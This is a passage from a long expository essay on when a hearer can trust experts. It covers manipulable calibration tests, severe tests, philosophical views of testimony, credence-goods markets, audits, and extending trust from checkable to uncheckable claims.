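In a refutation contract, any later payment goes from Bob to Alice. The demand for a falsifiable theory was one such contract and it failed, but others can succeed. Olszewski and Sandroni's example uses Popper's swans. Alice reads Bob's theory and works out a number m large enough that the theory gives at most a 1 per cent chance of seeing m or more white swans followed by one of another colour. She pays him 0.1 at once and charges him 1 if that sequence occurs. If Bob is informed, he expects to make at least 0.09.

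Suppose an ignorant Bob picks a theory at random. Whatever odds he uses to pick it, some number of swans is at least as large as Alice's m for at least 90 per cent of his choices. If exactly that many white swans appear and then a black one, he pays the penalty at least 90 per cent of the time and expects to lose at least 0.8. Bob judges every contract by its worst case, so he refuses this one.

This result depends on Bob's pessimism, though it merely strengthened the earlier theorem. He refuses only because the first black swan might arrive after a very long wait. An impostor who thought this unlikely would take the money. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge the weakness and point to a more complex contract under which ignorant experts fail on many more histories. But their *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008) shows that this helps only to a limited extent. For any probability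 distribution over the possible data, an ignorant expert can randomise so that he will probably pass, except on data to which the distribution gives very little probability.

Another remedy is to restrict what experts may doubt. Al-Najjar, Pomatto and Sandroni (2014), in *Claim Validation*, start from Hume's argument that no amount of evidence can establish a general claim such as "all swans are white". They find that if experts may remain sceptical of such claims, an impostor can strategically avoid rejection by not committing himself. A tester can reject impostors if she requires experts to accept that a claim with enough evidence behind it is probably true.

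### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can bring his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, provided he may randomise his forecasts. The paper describes forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster may not randomise, Nature wins, for example by making it rain on exactly those days when he puts the chance of rain below 50 per cent.

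*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a simple way for a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather to pass a calibration check. Suppose he uses only multiples of 10 per cent and, for each one, tracks how many more wet days there have been than the forecast implied. He has said "40 per cent" on 200 days, of which 100 were wet instead of 80, an excess of 20. He has said "50 per cent" on another 200, of which 90 were wet instead of 100, an excess of −10. For tomorrow, he says "40 per cent" with probability one third and "50 per cent" with probability two thirds, because the error for "40 per cent" is twice as large.

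Rain would make the record worse at 40 and better at 50, and a dry day would do the reverse. The odds make the two effects nearly cancel. The two squared errors add up to 500, and this total will rise by about 1.6 on average whether it rains or not. Most of that rise comes from the gap between 40 and 50, so spacing the forecasts more closely reduces it.

A forecast of 0 per cent can only have been too low, and one of 100 per cent can only have been too high, so the forecaster can always find either a forecast with no error or two neighbouring forecasts with opposite errors. With a slight refinement and forecasts spaced one percentage point apart, the method guarantees a long-run average error of at most half a percentage point.

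Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster only balances his past errors. They think calibration is so easy to achieve that nobody should be surprised to see it often, though they don't claim that well-known, well-calibrated forecasters are backcasting.

Such forecasts still have some value. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that someone who treats calibrated forecasts as true probabilities could have gained almost nothing in the long run by consistently responding to each forecast in some other way. But he may still lack a great deal of useful information, like anyone who relied on the forecaster who said "40 per cent" every day.

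For this reason, Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing experts by the Brier score, which measures resolution as well as calibration. An ignorant forecaster can't reliably get a low Brier score by balancing errors. But he can beat a badly calibrated expert if he hears the expert's forecast first. He looks up how often it rained on earlier days with the same forecast and announces that frequency. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run his Brier score is lower than the expert's by at least the expert's calibration error.

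A hearer could correct the forecasts of Tetlock's experts in much the same way. If a hearer saw only the two scores and replaced the expert with the copier, the copier would soon have nothing to copy.

### Where the impossibility results stop

Calibration is one of many tests that an ignorant source can pass. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) study tests that use only the forecasts and outcomes so far and are very unlikely to reject an expert who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. They prove that an ignorant expert who knows such a test can pass it with high probability.

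The easiest example is a test that compares the average forecast with the overall proportion of wet days. The forecaster says "100 per cent" if his forecasts have been too low on average, "0 per cent" if too high and "50 per cent" if exactly right. The two averages converge, although the forecasts are absurd. Running several tests at once doesn't solve the problem. According to Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, a forecaster who knows the list of tests can pass them all, even if the list is countably infinite.

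Alice can avoid the first condition by making the expert commit to a whole theory in advance, including what he would predict after events that may never happen. There are then tests that an ignorant expert can't be sure of passing. But in their paper on strategic manipulation, Olszewski and Sandroni show that he can still put off rejection for as many periods as he likes, if he fixes the number beforehand. If he chooses more periods than Alice will ever have data for, she will probably never catch him.

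The second condition does not hold for the client with the roofs. Suppose he asks the adviser a yes-or-no question about each of twenty roofs, opens them up to check, and keeps the adviser only if at least eighteen answers were right. An adviser who tosses a coin has about one chance in 5,000 of passing, whatever the roofs are like. An ignorant adviser can do better only if he can guess how most of the roofs will turn out.

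But the client's test would also reject an expert who knew that each roof had an even chance of lasting. The theorems apply only to tests that such an expert would pass. The client may not mind rejecting this expert, who can't help them choose between the houses. When the questions are hard to answer, though, the test will reject people who know this and say so, and it may occasionally pass a confident guesser.

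### Choosing the hits, the questions and the sample

A source that knows nothing can still look good on a check. Suppose a tipster publishes 1,024 newsletters under different names. Each predicts whether a share price will rise or fall in each of the next ten weeks, and together they cover every possible sequence. After ten weeks, exactly one newsletter has a perfect record, and the tipster advertises it and closes the others.

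All ten of its predictions were falsifiable, and anyone can check that they came true. A reader who thought it was the only newsletter would conclude that this record was 357 times as likely to come from a tipster who is right 90 per cent of the time as from one who tosses a coin. But the tipster was certain to have a perfect record to advertise, so the record is no evidence that he knows anything about shares. The reader needs a list of all the predictions that someone other than the tipster has held since before the outcomes were known.

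Safe predictions also produce good records. If 98 per cent of roofs last another year, an adviser who always says "it will last the year" will be right 98 per cent of the time. A run of a hundred correct predictions would be only about 7.5 times as likely from an adviser who never makes a mistake as from one who gives this answer without looking.

The source may also choose which claims the hearer checks. An adviser who was right about sixty roofs out of a hundred, and has since learned which sixty, can invite the client to inspect twenty of those, and the client will find no mistakes. In the earlier calculation, eighteen right answers out of twenty were good evidence of accuracy only because the adviser did not choose which roofs the client opened.

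### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have found the claim false, had it been false. This requirement covers all these cases. If Bob doesn't know what is in the urn, the draw has only a 10 per cent chance of catching him, so his success is poor evidence that he does know. The theory about blocks of coin tosses has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being found false. By contrast, a test on twenty roofs chosen by the client would expose a coin-tosser 4,999 times in 5,000.

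The requirement concerns only one part of the likelihood ratio, the probability of passing if the claim is false. The probability of passing if the claim is true matters too, since a test that nearly everyone fails, even experts, is severe but won't help a hearer find an expert. It also isn't always obvious how a source would behave if the claim were false. For example, a calibration test will catch an honest forecaster who is overconfident but miss an ignorant one who balances his errors. The hearer therefore needs to ask how likely a source would be to pass if it knew nothing and tried to look knowledgeable.

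By this standard, Croesus's first question to the oracles was a severe test, and his question about the war was not.

This kind of evidence requires claims that can be checked, because a source can't fail a check nobody can make. But checkable claims aren't enough, because a source that knows nothing may still be almost certain to pass the checks.

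## Is it reasonable to trust people whom one cannot check?

Nearly everything a person knows came from someone else, and most people have checked hardly any of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who points out that many people have never seen a baby born, and that most have never examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations that show the lights in the sky are immensely distant. In another quoted passage, Coady describes ringing the telephone company about a bill he couldn't find. An anonymous voice told him that he owed $165, due by 15 June, and he believed it without considering whether the speaker was honest or competent. If people could reasonably believe only what they had checked, they would have to give up most of what they believe about geography, history and science.

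The thesis of the first section is that a hearer needs grounds for thinking a source is right, but that these don't have to come from the hearer's own checks. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what other grounds there are, and whether a hearer needs any.

### Hume and the missing observations

In his essay "Of Miracles", Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. He thought people trust testimony only because they have observed that witnesses usually tell the truth and that the facts usually match what witnesses report. On this view, Coady had a record to go on when he believed the voice on the telephone, but it was the record of people in general, not of that speaker.

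The same reasoning shows when a hearer should reject testimony. Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if the testimony's falsehood would be even more miraculous. Suppose a miracle has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and a witness would certainly report it if it happened but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it if it didn't. The report's likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the miracle's probability to only about 1 in 1,000. The report is more likely true than false only if false reports of this kind are rarer than the miracle.

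O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, reports Coady's objection that Hume never made clear whose observations he meant, which Coady called a "fatal ambiguity". If Hume meant one person's observations, there are far too few. Someone may have confirmed a few thousand remarks by neighbours and shopkeepers, but none about the structure of DNA. If Hume meant everybody's combined observations, each person knows about nearly all of them only because other people said so. The argument would then rely on testimony to show that testimony is reliable, much as Roxanne relied on her fuel gauge to show that the gauge worked.

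Hume's defenders reply that one person's experience can confirm more of what others say than Coady allows. A driver who follows a stranger's directions soon finds out whether they were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such confirmations come from many informants in different settings, and that people whose plans kept failing would stop relying on what they were told. Goldman suggests that the evidence starts in infancy. A child who hears someone talk about the furry cat can usually see the cat, and can also see that the speaker is looking at it. The child could easily conclude that people talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman is tentative about this, noting that babies may be able to interpret speech only by assuming that speakers are talking about what they can see, in which case babies assume the match rather than discover it.

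Other defenders think Coady misread Hume. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that people learn about human nature by observing true reports, and that this knowledge justifies them in believing testimony. Someone who has learned why people lie and how they make mistakes could then judge a kind of report he has never been able to check. *Is Hume really a reductivist?* (2002) argues that Hume had no theory of testimony. On this reading, he thought it natural to accept what people say, and meant only that everyone learns how testimony works from being told things that are plainly true.

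Coady had another argument that would make the missing observations unnecessary. If Hume were right, people might have discovered that testimony never matches the facts. To test this possibility, Coady imagined Martians whose apparent reports were always false as far as anyone could observe, and asked what reason there would be to think they were reporting anything. He concluded that some connection between testimony and truth must hold before anyone collects evidence for it.

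Even if a language can exist only when most of its speakers' beliefs are true, that gives the client no assurance about a roof. As the encyclopedia entry points out, most of those beliefs are too dull to mention, such as the belief that bacteria do not study physics. People tell each other things they think the hearer doesn't already know, and these are among their riskier beliefs. Hume's kind of evidence gives more assurance, but it comes mostly from matters like directions and names, where a mistake soon shows. There is much less of it for roofs and medicine.

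### Trust as the default

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought hearers can start trusting without such evidence. He held that God meant people to be social, and so gave them a tendency to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. The philosopher Tyler Burge defended a similar view in 1993 without the theology. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person may accept anything presented to him as true if he understands it and has no stronger reason to reject it. Burge insists that this entitlement does not come from experience, so a hearer doesn't have to collect observations before relying on it.

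The default-trust view describes people's behavior very well. Suppose a guest at a party expects to meet a man called Fred, but the man introduces himself as Sam. The guest drops the old belief at once, on a stranger's word alone. People also seldom have much reason to lie about such things, and Burge calls lying for fun "a form of craziness". But a follower of Hume could agree that people seldom have reason to lie, and count this as something people have learned about each other.

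Elizabeth Fricker calls this kind of rule "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She thinks that hearers may presume a speaker is sincere but not reliable, and that they must always monitor the speaker critically, since insincerity and honest mistakes are both quite possible. Research on children gives her some support. According to the encyclopedia entry, young children trust what people tell them, but more selectively than Reid's account suggests.

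It isn't clear how much Fricker's monitoring requires. If it requires only that hearers would notice any signs of untrustworthiness, a defender of default trust can agree, because such signs would be a reason not to believe the speaker. If it requires hearers to make a special effort each time, hardly anyone could do it, and Coady would have had to investigate the telephone company's clerk. Either way, monitoring can detect only the signs a speaker gives. It may expose a nervous liar, but an adviser who sincerely believes a mistaken theory about moss will look and sound like one who is right.

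The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. Goldman imagines a driver in a parked car with his eyes shut while somebody nearby describes the make and colour of the passing cars. The driver is entitled to believe the descriptions, but if he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he should stop believing them. Burge and Hume can both accept this, so they disagree mainly about speakers the hearer knows nothing about, who are rare. Default trust also doesn't help a hearer choose between two experts who contradict each other, because it gives him the same right to believe both.

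Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, argues that philosophers have built their theories on the wrong examples, such as a stranger giving directions, who has no special expertise and nothing to gain from a wrong answer. But people often depend on someone who knows much more than they do and also wants something from them. A salesperson wants a sale, and a doctor may want the patient to accept that a bad result was bad luck. Guerrero says the hearer in these cases already has a reason for doubt, so the default of trust doesn't apply.

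He adds that a hearer may fail to gain knowledge in such a case even if the expert knows the truth and tells it. The hearer could easily have met an expert who said something false, and wouldn't have noticed the difference. Guerrero thinks people may be in this position most of the time, but he admits there are no good data either way. The client is certainly in this position if his adviser earns a commission on each house he buys.

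### Letting others do the checking

Experts also depend on other people's word. An epidemiologist may use figures from fifty hospitals and a statistical method somebody else devised, without being able to verify either. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that appeals to authority are an essential part of much of what people know. In a later paper, he concluded that much of this knowledge rests on the trustworthiness of the people in a research community. He called this reliance at least partly blind. Goldman objects that the word "blind" suggests nobody could be rationally justified in trusting an expert, a sceptical conclusion even if Hardwig didn't want one.

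Science also seems to offer a way between blind trust and personal checking. Perhaps a hearer doesn't need to check a claim as long as somebody independent can, and errors would come to light. The encyclopedia entry describes how this might work. Scientists compete, and they get credit for publishing the mistakes they find in each other's work, with more credit for more notable claims. Someone who knows this has a reason to believe a published result he can't follow.

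The value of this reason depends on how likely an error is to surface. Suppose a hearer gives a published result an 80 per cent chance of being right. If it were wrong, there is a 90 per cent chance that by now another scientist would have shown this and the hearer would have heard. Assume too that nobody wrongly reports errors in correct results. If the hearer has heard of no error, the probability that the result is right becomes

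0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1)

which is about 98 per cent. If errors surfaced only 10 per cent of the time, it would be about 82 per cent, and if nobody ever looked, it would stay at 80. Hearing nothing is like seeing no animals in the barn, which means a lot for elephants but little for mice.

In daily life, this position mostly agrees with the default-trust view, since the hearer can believe an expert without investigating anything. But it agrees with Hume and Fricker about why that is reasonable. The hearer needs some evidence that other people are checking, that they would speak up, and that he would hear them. It isn't enough that somebody could check. A builder could have opened all hundred roofs in the first section, but nobody did, so the client could learn nothing from the lack of complaints.

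That evidence is hard to get even for science. The encyclopedia entry treats the rarity of major fraud as a sign that replication and peer review (assessment by other experts) work well. It cites a 1996 overview that found no reliable data on scientific misconduct but described serious misconduct as probably rare. Yet a field could expose few frauds either because its members are honest or because its checks are poor. To find out which, somebody could plant errors in papers and count how many the reviewers catch.

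The position fails altogether in closed communities. Yardley (2021), in *When to Trust Authoritative Testimony*, describes small groups, such as people who reject vaccines or believe that the Earth is flat, whose members trust each other against the consensus of outside experts. If such a group ignores outsiders and expels members who find mistakes, errors will almost never surface, so its members learn nothing from the lack of objections. They may not realise this, because the group can have its own journals and specialists, and the specialists can all agree. The problem also occurs outside fringe groups. Guerrero notes that industries have set up "peer-reviewed" journals to support the experts they prefer, and that self-regulating professions struggle to expel members who fall below their standards.

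A newcomer can't easily tell an open community from a closed one. Yardley observes that novices learn who the authorities are from other authorities. Even if every community decides for itself whom to count as an expert, outsiders can check those experts on some questions against outcomes that anyone can see, such as an eclipse. On other questions, they can at least look at how the community treats criticism. Guerrero lists several warning signs that don't require expertise in the subject, including experts who refuse to disclose their data, avoid review by other experts, or repeat a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation. Outsiders could also ask whether the community has ever withdrawn an important claim because one of its own members found a mistake.

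### Arguments, credentials and interests

A hearer who can't check a claim, and doesn't know whether anyone else has, can still rely on a few things besides a track record. Guerrero thinks they are all weaker than they look.

One possible sign of expertise is how an expert argues. Goldman suggests that novices who can't follow a debate may still notice that one expert always has a ready answer to the other's objections, while the other hesitates. The best explanation may be that the first expert knows more. But a coach can teach a witness to answer every objection confidently, whether or not the answers are sound, and novices who can't judge the content can't detect this. Lawyers prepare witnesses for court because it works on people who can't judge the evidence for themselves.

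Credentials are harder to fake than confidence, and they help a great deal in telling experts from everyone else. But relying on a credential means trusting whoever awarded it. Some institutions hand out worthless certificates, and in some professional ratings nearly everyone is "excellent". An expert with a real qualification in one subject may use it to claim authority in a neighbouring one, and a novice may not know where the first subject ends. Even a sound qualification mainly shows that a person is competent, and a qualified mechanic can still recommend repairs that the car doesn't need.

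To decide whether to trust an expert he cannot check, the hearer needs to know about the expert's interests. If a company pays someone to deny a danger, and he would deny it whether or not it existed, his denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the hearer can ignore it. Most cases are less clear. Nearly every expert has some interest in being believed, if only for his reputation, and this can also motivate him to get things right. Disclosure helps little when all the available experts have the same interest. Customers already know that mechanics have an interest in selling repairs, but they still don't know whether a particular car needs new brakes. Agreement between experts with different interests is better evidence.

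Sometimes an expert's interests can be changed so that the expert also loses if the advice is bad. A lawyer who is paid only for winning has a reason not to recommend a hopeless case. Before the year 2000, people feared that the change of date would make computers fail. Guerrero retells a story in which the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines were in the air on one of its planes at midnight. A passenger on that flight wouldn't have needed to understand the software or judge the officials' characters. Guerrero remarks that such arrangements remove the need to solve the problem of relying on expert testimony more than they solve it.

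Rewards and penalties for experts work only if somebody can observe whether the expert succeeded at what matters. Companies have paid executives according to the share price, and some executives committed fraud to raise it. A patient can sue a careless doctor, but the court will usually need other doctors to say what a careful one would have done.

### When buyers never learn what they needed

Markets for repairs and medical care are a good place to study these arrangements, because buyers may never find out whether the seller's advice was right. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni named such purchases credence goods in 1973. A buyer can judge a bottle of wine by drinking it, but someone who pays for a large car repair learns only that the car now runs, not whether a smaller repair would have been enough. Levy's driver had this problem with the brake pads.

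Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three ways a garage can cheat. It can do too little to fix the car (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment), or do the right repair and charge for a bigger one (overcharging). They cite studies suggesting that these practices are common. In one American survey, more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family was. That fits with overtreatment of patients who can't judge the advice, though doctors' families may differ from other patients in other ways.

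Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to find out what keeps sellers honest, with 936 participants playing buyers and sellers. Each seller posted prices for a high-quality and a low-quality treatment. Buyers then decided whether to trade, knowing how likely they were to need the high-quality treatment but not whether they did. If a buyer traded, the seller learned which treatment the buyer needed, chose one to provide and charged one of the two prices. A treatment that met the buyer's need was worth a fixed amount to the buyer. The low-quality treatment cost the seller less but was worth nothing to a buyer who needed the high-quality one.

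The researchers switched four conditions on or off in every combination, which gave sixteen versions of the market.

| Condition | What it changed | What it left possible |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The seller had to provide a sufficient treatment | Overtreatment and overcharging |
| Verifiability | The seller had to charge for the treatment actually provided | Undertreatment and overtreatment |
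| Reputation | Buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before | Not knowing how a seller had treated others |
| Competition | Buyers could choose between several sellers and see their prices | All three kinds of cheating |

"Verifiability" here meant only that the buyer could see which treatment the seller had provided, not whether it was the one the buyer had needed. A garage customer would have verifiability if he could look under the bonnet and see that the mechanic had fitted the new part listed on the bill.

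In theory, either liability or verifiability should be enough to make the market efficient, with no useful trade lost and no treatment wasted. Suppose a small repair costs a garage $20 and a large one $60, and it charges $50 and $100. With no rules, it can do the small repair on every car, charge $100 and earn $80. Customers who expect this will stay away. Under verifiability, the garage can charge only for the repair it does, so it earns $30 on a small repair and $40 on a large one, and it will do large repairs on every car. But if it lowers the price of the large repair to $90, it earns $30 either way and has no reason to do the wrong one. Customers can work this out from the price list, so a garage that wants their business should set its prices this way. Under liability, the garage must get the car running, so it does the cheapest repair that works and charges for the large one. The customer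 may pay too much, but the car runs and the garage hasn't wasted any parts.

The participants' behaviour matched only half of this theory. Liability was crucial to efficiency, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Letting buyers recognise sellers made little difference, as the theory predicted. Competition lowered prices and produced as much trade as possible, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided too little.

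So buyers benefited far more from being sure that the treatment would work than from seeing which treatment they had received. Verifiability would have protected them only if sellers had chosen prices that removed the temptation to cheat and buyers had understood those prices. Liability protected buyers without any effort on their part, but only because the rules of the experiment made it impossible for a liable seller to provide too little treatment. The experiment therefore shows how valuable a working guarantee can be, but not how often the law provides one. Outside the laboratory, a customer may have to prove that the treatment was inadequate, and may need another expert to do so.

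A guarantee can also distort the advice. Suppose the client makes his adviser pay for any roof that fails after the adviser approves it, but gives him the same fee whatever he says. The adviser will then do best to condemn every roof. If the client follows this advice, he will miss every house with a good roof along with the bad ones. To prevent this, the client would have to find out what happened to the roofs on some of the houses he didn't buy.

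### What checking costs

Some philosophers think people already ask for too many checks. Yardley recounts Annette Baier's argument that trusting someone differs from merely relying on them, because a person who trusts accepts being vulnerable to another's will. On this view, people need trust once they stop checking. A parent who watches the babysitter on camera all evening isn't vulnerable to her in the same way, and has little need to trust her. The parent may still be right to use the camera, but someone who insisted on removing every vulnerability of this kind would have to do without most of what other people can offer.

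Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that checking can also make people less honest, because those who know that everything they write will become public may distort the truth. She gave the example of head teachers and employers who write bland, uninformative references. Readers then learn less from an open reference than they would have from a confidential one.

Nguyen (2022) argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that having to justify themselves to outsiders may change the work experts do, whereas in O'Neill's examples they go on doing the same work and only give false reasons for it. Many of an expert's reasons make sense only to people with the same training. If experts must justify every decision to outsiders, they will be under pressure to make only decisions that outsiders can understand. The same can happen to a group whose members understand something through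 shared experience, such as living under a particular kind of oppression, and can't easily explain it to anyone else.

His main example is Charity Navigator, an organisation that rates charities for donors. For much of its existence, it relied heavily on one figure, the share of donations that a charity spent on running costs. Donors could easily understand this figure, and a low one looked like a sign of honesty. But charities competed for better ratings by cutting staff and administration, often so far that they became worse at helping people. Donors could check the figure, but the check made it a poorer guide to how much good a charity did, which was what they wanted to know.

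Nguyen would keep such checks because they expose bias and corruption. He thinks people have to choose in each case which harm to accept. Close oversight makes most sense when the experts are likely to be corrupt and the overseers are careful and well informed. It does most harm when skilled, well-meaning experts answer to people who don't understand the work. He adds that this is no insult to the public, because a nuclear scientist is also a novice in medicine, farming and art history.

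Experts can avoid part of this burden by checking each other. Nguyen separates openness towards the public from openness towards other experts, as when an epidemiologist shares data with other epidemiologists. Colleagues can follow a technical reason, so experts don't have to replace it with a simpler one or drop a decision that only specialists would understand. Nguyen says that replacing public scrutiny with expert scrutiny reduces the burden without removing it. Constant scrutiny is still an intrusion, and experts may still avoid a sound judgement that they can't explain even to a colleague. The public also has to trust the colleagues, who may share the training, interests and mistakes of the person they are checking.

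His argument is also weaker against checking people's results than against demanding their reasons. If the hospital had made Kahneman and Klein's nurses justify each warning from the textbooks, they would have had to ignore the signs that no textbook listed. Comparing their warnings with the blood tests required no explanation. A charity has no equivalent of a blood test, which is why donors were looking at its running costs.

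## Can trust earned on checkable questions extend to uncheckable ones?

People who can check a source's answers to some questions often want its answers to others that they can't check. In 1610, Galileo had to persuade people to trust what his telescope showed near Jupiter. He saw points of light there, but nobody could go and find out whether they were moons or flaws in the instrument. But he could point the telescope at a distant building and let his critics walk over to check what it showed.

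In *Real Realism* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher used this example to argue that people can extend their ordinary ways of finding things out to things they can't observe. He called the argument the Galilean strategy. Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. The method gives correct answers up to and along the vague boundary between what people can check without it and what they can't.
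2. The reasons people have given for thinking that this boundary affects the method's reliability are mistaken.
3. Therefore, the method also gives correct answers beyond the boundary.

Galileo supported the first premise with borderline cases, details that sharp-eyed people could see unaided but others could see only through the telescope. He supported the second by cataloguing changes in the heavens, to counter the belief that they were unchanging and unlike the Earth. People who had seen the telescope work in Venice did not worry that it would fail in London, and he wanted them to be just as confident when they pointed it at the sky.

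Magnus thinks a critic can reasonably ask for more, because having no reason to expect failure is not a reason to expect success. He therefore adds the premise that there is a significant positive reason to expect the method's success to carry over. The argument depends mostly on this continuity premise. For the telescope, the reason is that it is the same instrument, used in the same way, whether it points at a bell tower or at Jupiter.

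Even so, the telescope seemed to behave somewhat differently in the sky than on Earth. Course notes from NYU quote Galileo's remark that it did not appear to enlarge stars in the same proportion as other objects. A critic could have taken this as a sign that the telescope failed in the heavens. Galileo explained that stars look too large to the naked eye because of glare, which the telescope removes. So he had to explain something about how the telescope worked, as well as demonstrate that it worked.

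Galileo also had evidence from the sky itself, where he could not check the telescope directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) points out that a primitive telescope might well produce spurious specks of light, but those specks would be very unlikely to go into eclipse and follow Kepler's third law, which relates the size of an orbit to the time it takes.

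People can repeat the strategy with new instruments. Scientists can compare an electron microscope with an optical one on a specimen's larger features, which both can show, before trusting the electron microscope with smaller ones. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen replies that someone who sees a tree reflected in water can also look at the tree, but nobody can look at a microbe without an instrument. He concludes that people may choose whether to believe in microbes or remain agnostic. Magnus thinks the strategy defeats this position for microscopes. But he rejects Kitcher's further use of it to show that scientific theories that make successful predictions are true. Successful theories don't share a physical makeup as telescopes do, so their success in one area is less reason to expect truth in another. A human adviser falls somewhere between a telescope and a collection of theories, since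 the same person may inspect a roof's beams carefully but guess about its tiles.

### The experimenter's regress

Physicists looking for something nobody has ever detected need a working detector to find out whether it exists. But a detector works if it gives the right result, and they don't yet know what the right result is. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenter's regress.

Harry Collins's main example was Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts. Six other experiments found nothing. If waves of that strength were reaching the Earth, Weber's detector was good and his critics' detectors were bad, and if they weren't, the opposite was true. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) recalls that he began his fieldwork on the subject in 1972 and set out the argument in 1975. He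 held that evidence and method alone could not decide between Weber and his critics, and that the physicists ended the regress through negotiation, shaped partly by their careers and other interests.

Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, replied that the physicists did have a known signal. The critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and could pick them up. Weber's method of analysis failed to find such pulses, even when his critics applied it. The critics also used his method on their own data and found no waves. The encyclopedia entry, which Franklin co-wrote, lists other problems. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he once reported coincidences between sets of data recorded four hours apart. A real wave would have reached both detectors almost at once, so a method that found coincidences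 in those data could find them without any waves. By 1975, according to Nautilus, physicists agreed that Weber had not substantiated his claim.

Collins did not think calibration could end the regress, because the pulse only stands in for a gravitational wave. It tests a detector only if a wave would affect the detector as the pulse does, which is the continuity premise again. Collins argues on his Cardiff University research page that Weber could have defended his case for longer by refusing to accept the value of this kind of calibration. Franklin says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is not at all typical of physics experiments.

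Collins is right that the pulses couldn't prove that a detector would respond to waves. But if Weber had rejected the pulses, he would have removed one piece of evidence against his claim without adding any in its favour. The four-hour gap would have remained a problem, since it has nothing to do with how waves affect a detector.

Physicists sometimes judge an instrument by whether it gives the answer they expect. Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors in their measurement of a magnetic property of the electron when the result matched their theory. Other physicists considered the measurement important enough to repeat many times, and they eventually agreed on a value that contradicted the theory. If nobody else had been able to repeat it, the mistake could have lasted much longer.

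### What a random audit can and can't show

Suppose the client's adviser works for a firm that has given 10,000 answers about whether a house's roof beams are sound. In 9,000 of the houses, a builder can check the beams through a hatch. The other 1,000 roofs are sealed, and nobody will ever open them. The client picks 300 of the 9,000 checkable answers at random and has a builder check them. The builder finds no errors.

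If the firm's error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in 300 answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. A firm with a higher error rate would have made at least one error in the sample more than 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. When an audit finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of answers checked gives a quick estimate of this bound. Checking 3,000 answers without finding an error would lower the bound to about 0.1 per cent, while checking only 20 would leave it at about 14 per cent. A single error among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6 per cent. The total number of answers hardly affects the bound, so checking 300 out of a million would give almost the same figure.

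The calculation assumes that the firm can't tell which answers the client will audit, and so can't take special care over them. The client can make sure of this by choosing the sample after the firm has given all its answers.

The bound also covers only the 9,000 answers from which he drew the sample. Suppose the firm is right 99 per cent of the time about roofs with a hatch but only 60 per cent of the time about sealed ones. It will make about 90 errors in the 9,000 answers about roofs with a hatch and 400 in the 1,000 about sealed roofs. More than four fifths of its errors will be in the tenth of its answers that nobody can check, but a typical audit of 300 answers will find only about three errors.

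Differences like this are likely to be common, because whatever lets a hearer check a claim often helps the source get it right. The hatch that lets the builder see the beams also let the firm's surveyor see them, but the surveyor has to judge a sealed roof from outside. The surveyor can also learn about past mistakes in houses with a hatch, and Kahneman and Klein thought experts need this kind of feedback to develop skill.

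If the client applies the 99 per cent figure to the sealed roofs, he will do worse than if he had no information. His Brier score on them will be about 0.39, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If he buys ten houses with sealed roofs, he will think there is a 90 per cent chance that all ten answers are right. If the errors are independent, the real chance is about 0.6 per cent.

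A bigger audit wouldn't warn him. A firm that is right 99 per cent of the time about all roofs would be just as likely to produce any given audit result as this one, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. If c is the probability the client gives to the firm being equally good at both, and the only alternative is 60 per cent, he should expect its accuracy on sealed roofs to be

0.99c + 0.60(1 − c)

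If he thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, he should expect about 80 per cent. To expect 95 per cent, he would have to be about 90 per cent sure that the firm is as good at judging sealed roofs as it is at judging the others, and the audit gives him no reason to be.

### Cognitive islands

Some fields may give outsiders no way to check who is an expert, even indirectly. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if only someone with expertise in it can recognise an expert. This happens when the field has no test that outsiders can judge and no link to another field that has one. Particle physics lacks such a test, since outsiders can't tell a good paper from a bad one. But nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work. Kitcher calls checking a field this way indirect calibration. Nguyen suggests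 that ethics and aesthetics have no comparable link, though he does not try to prove it.

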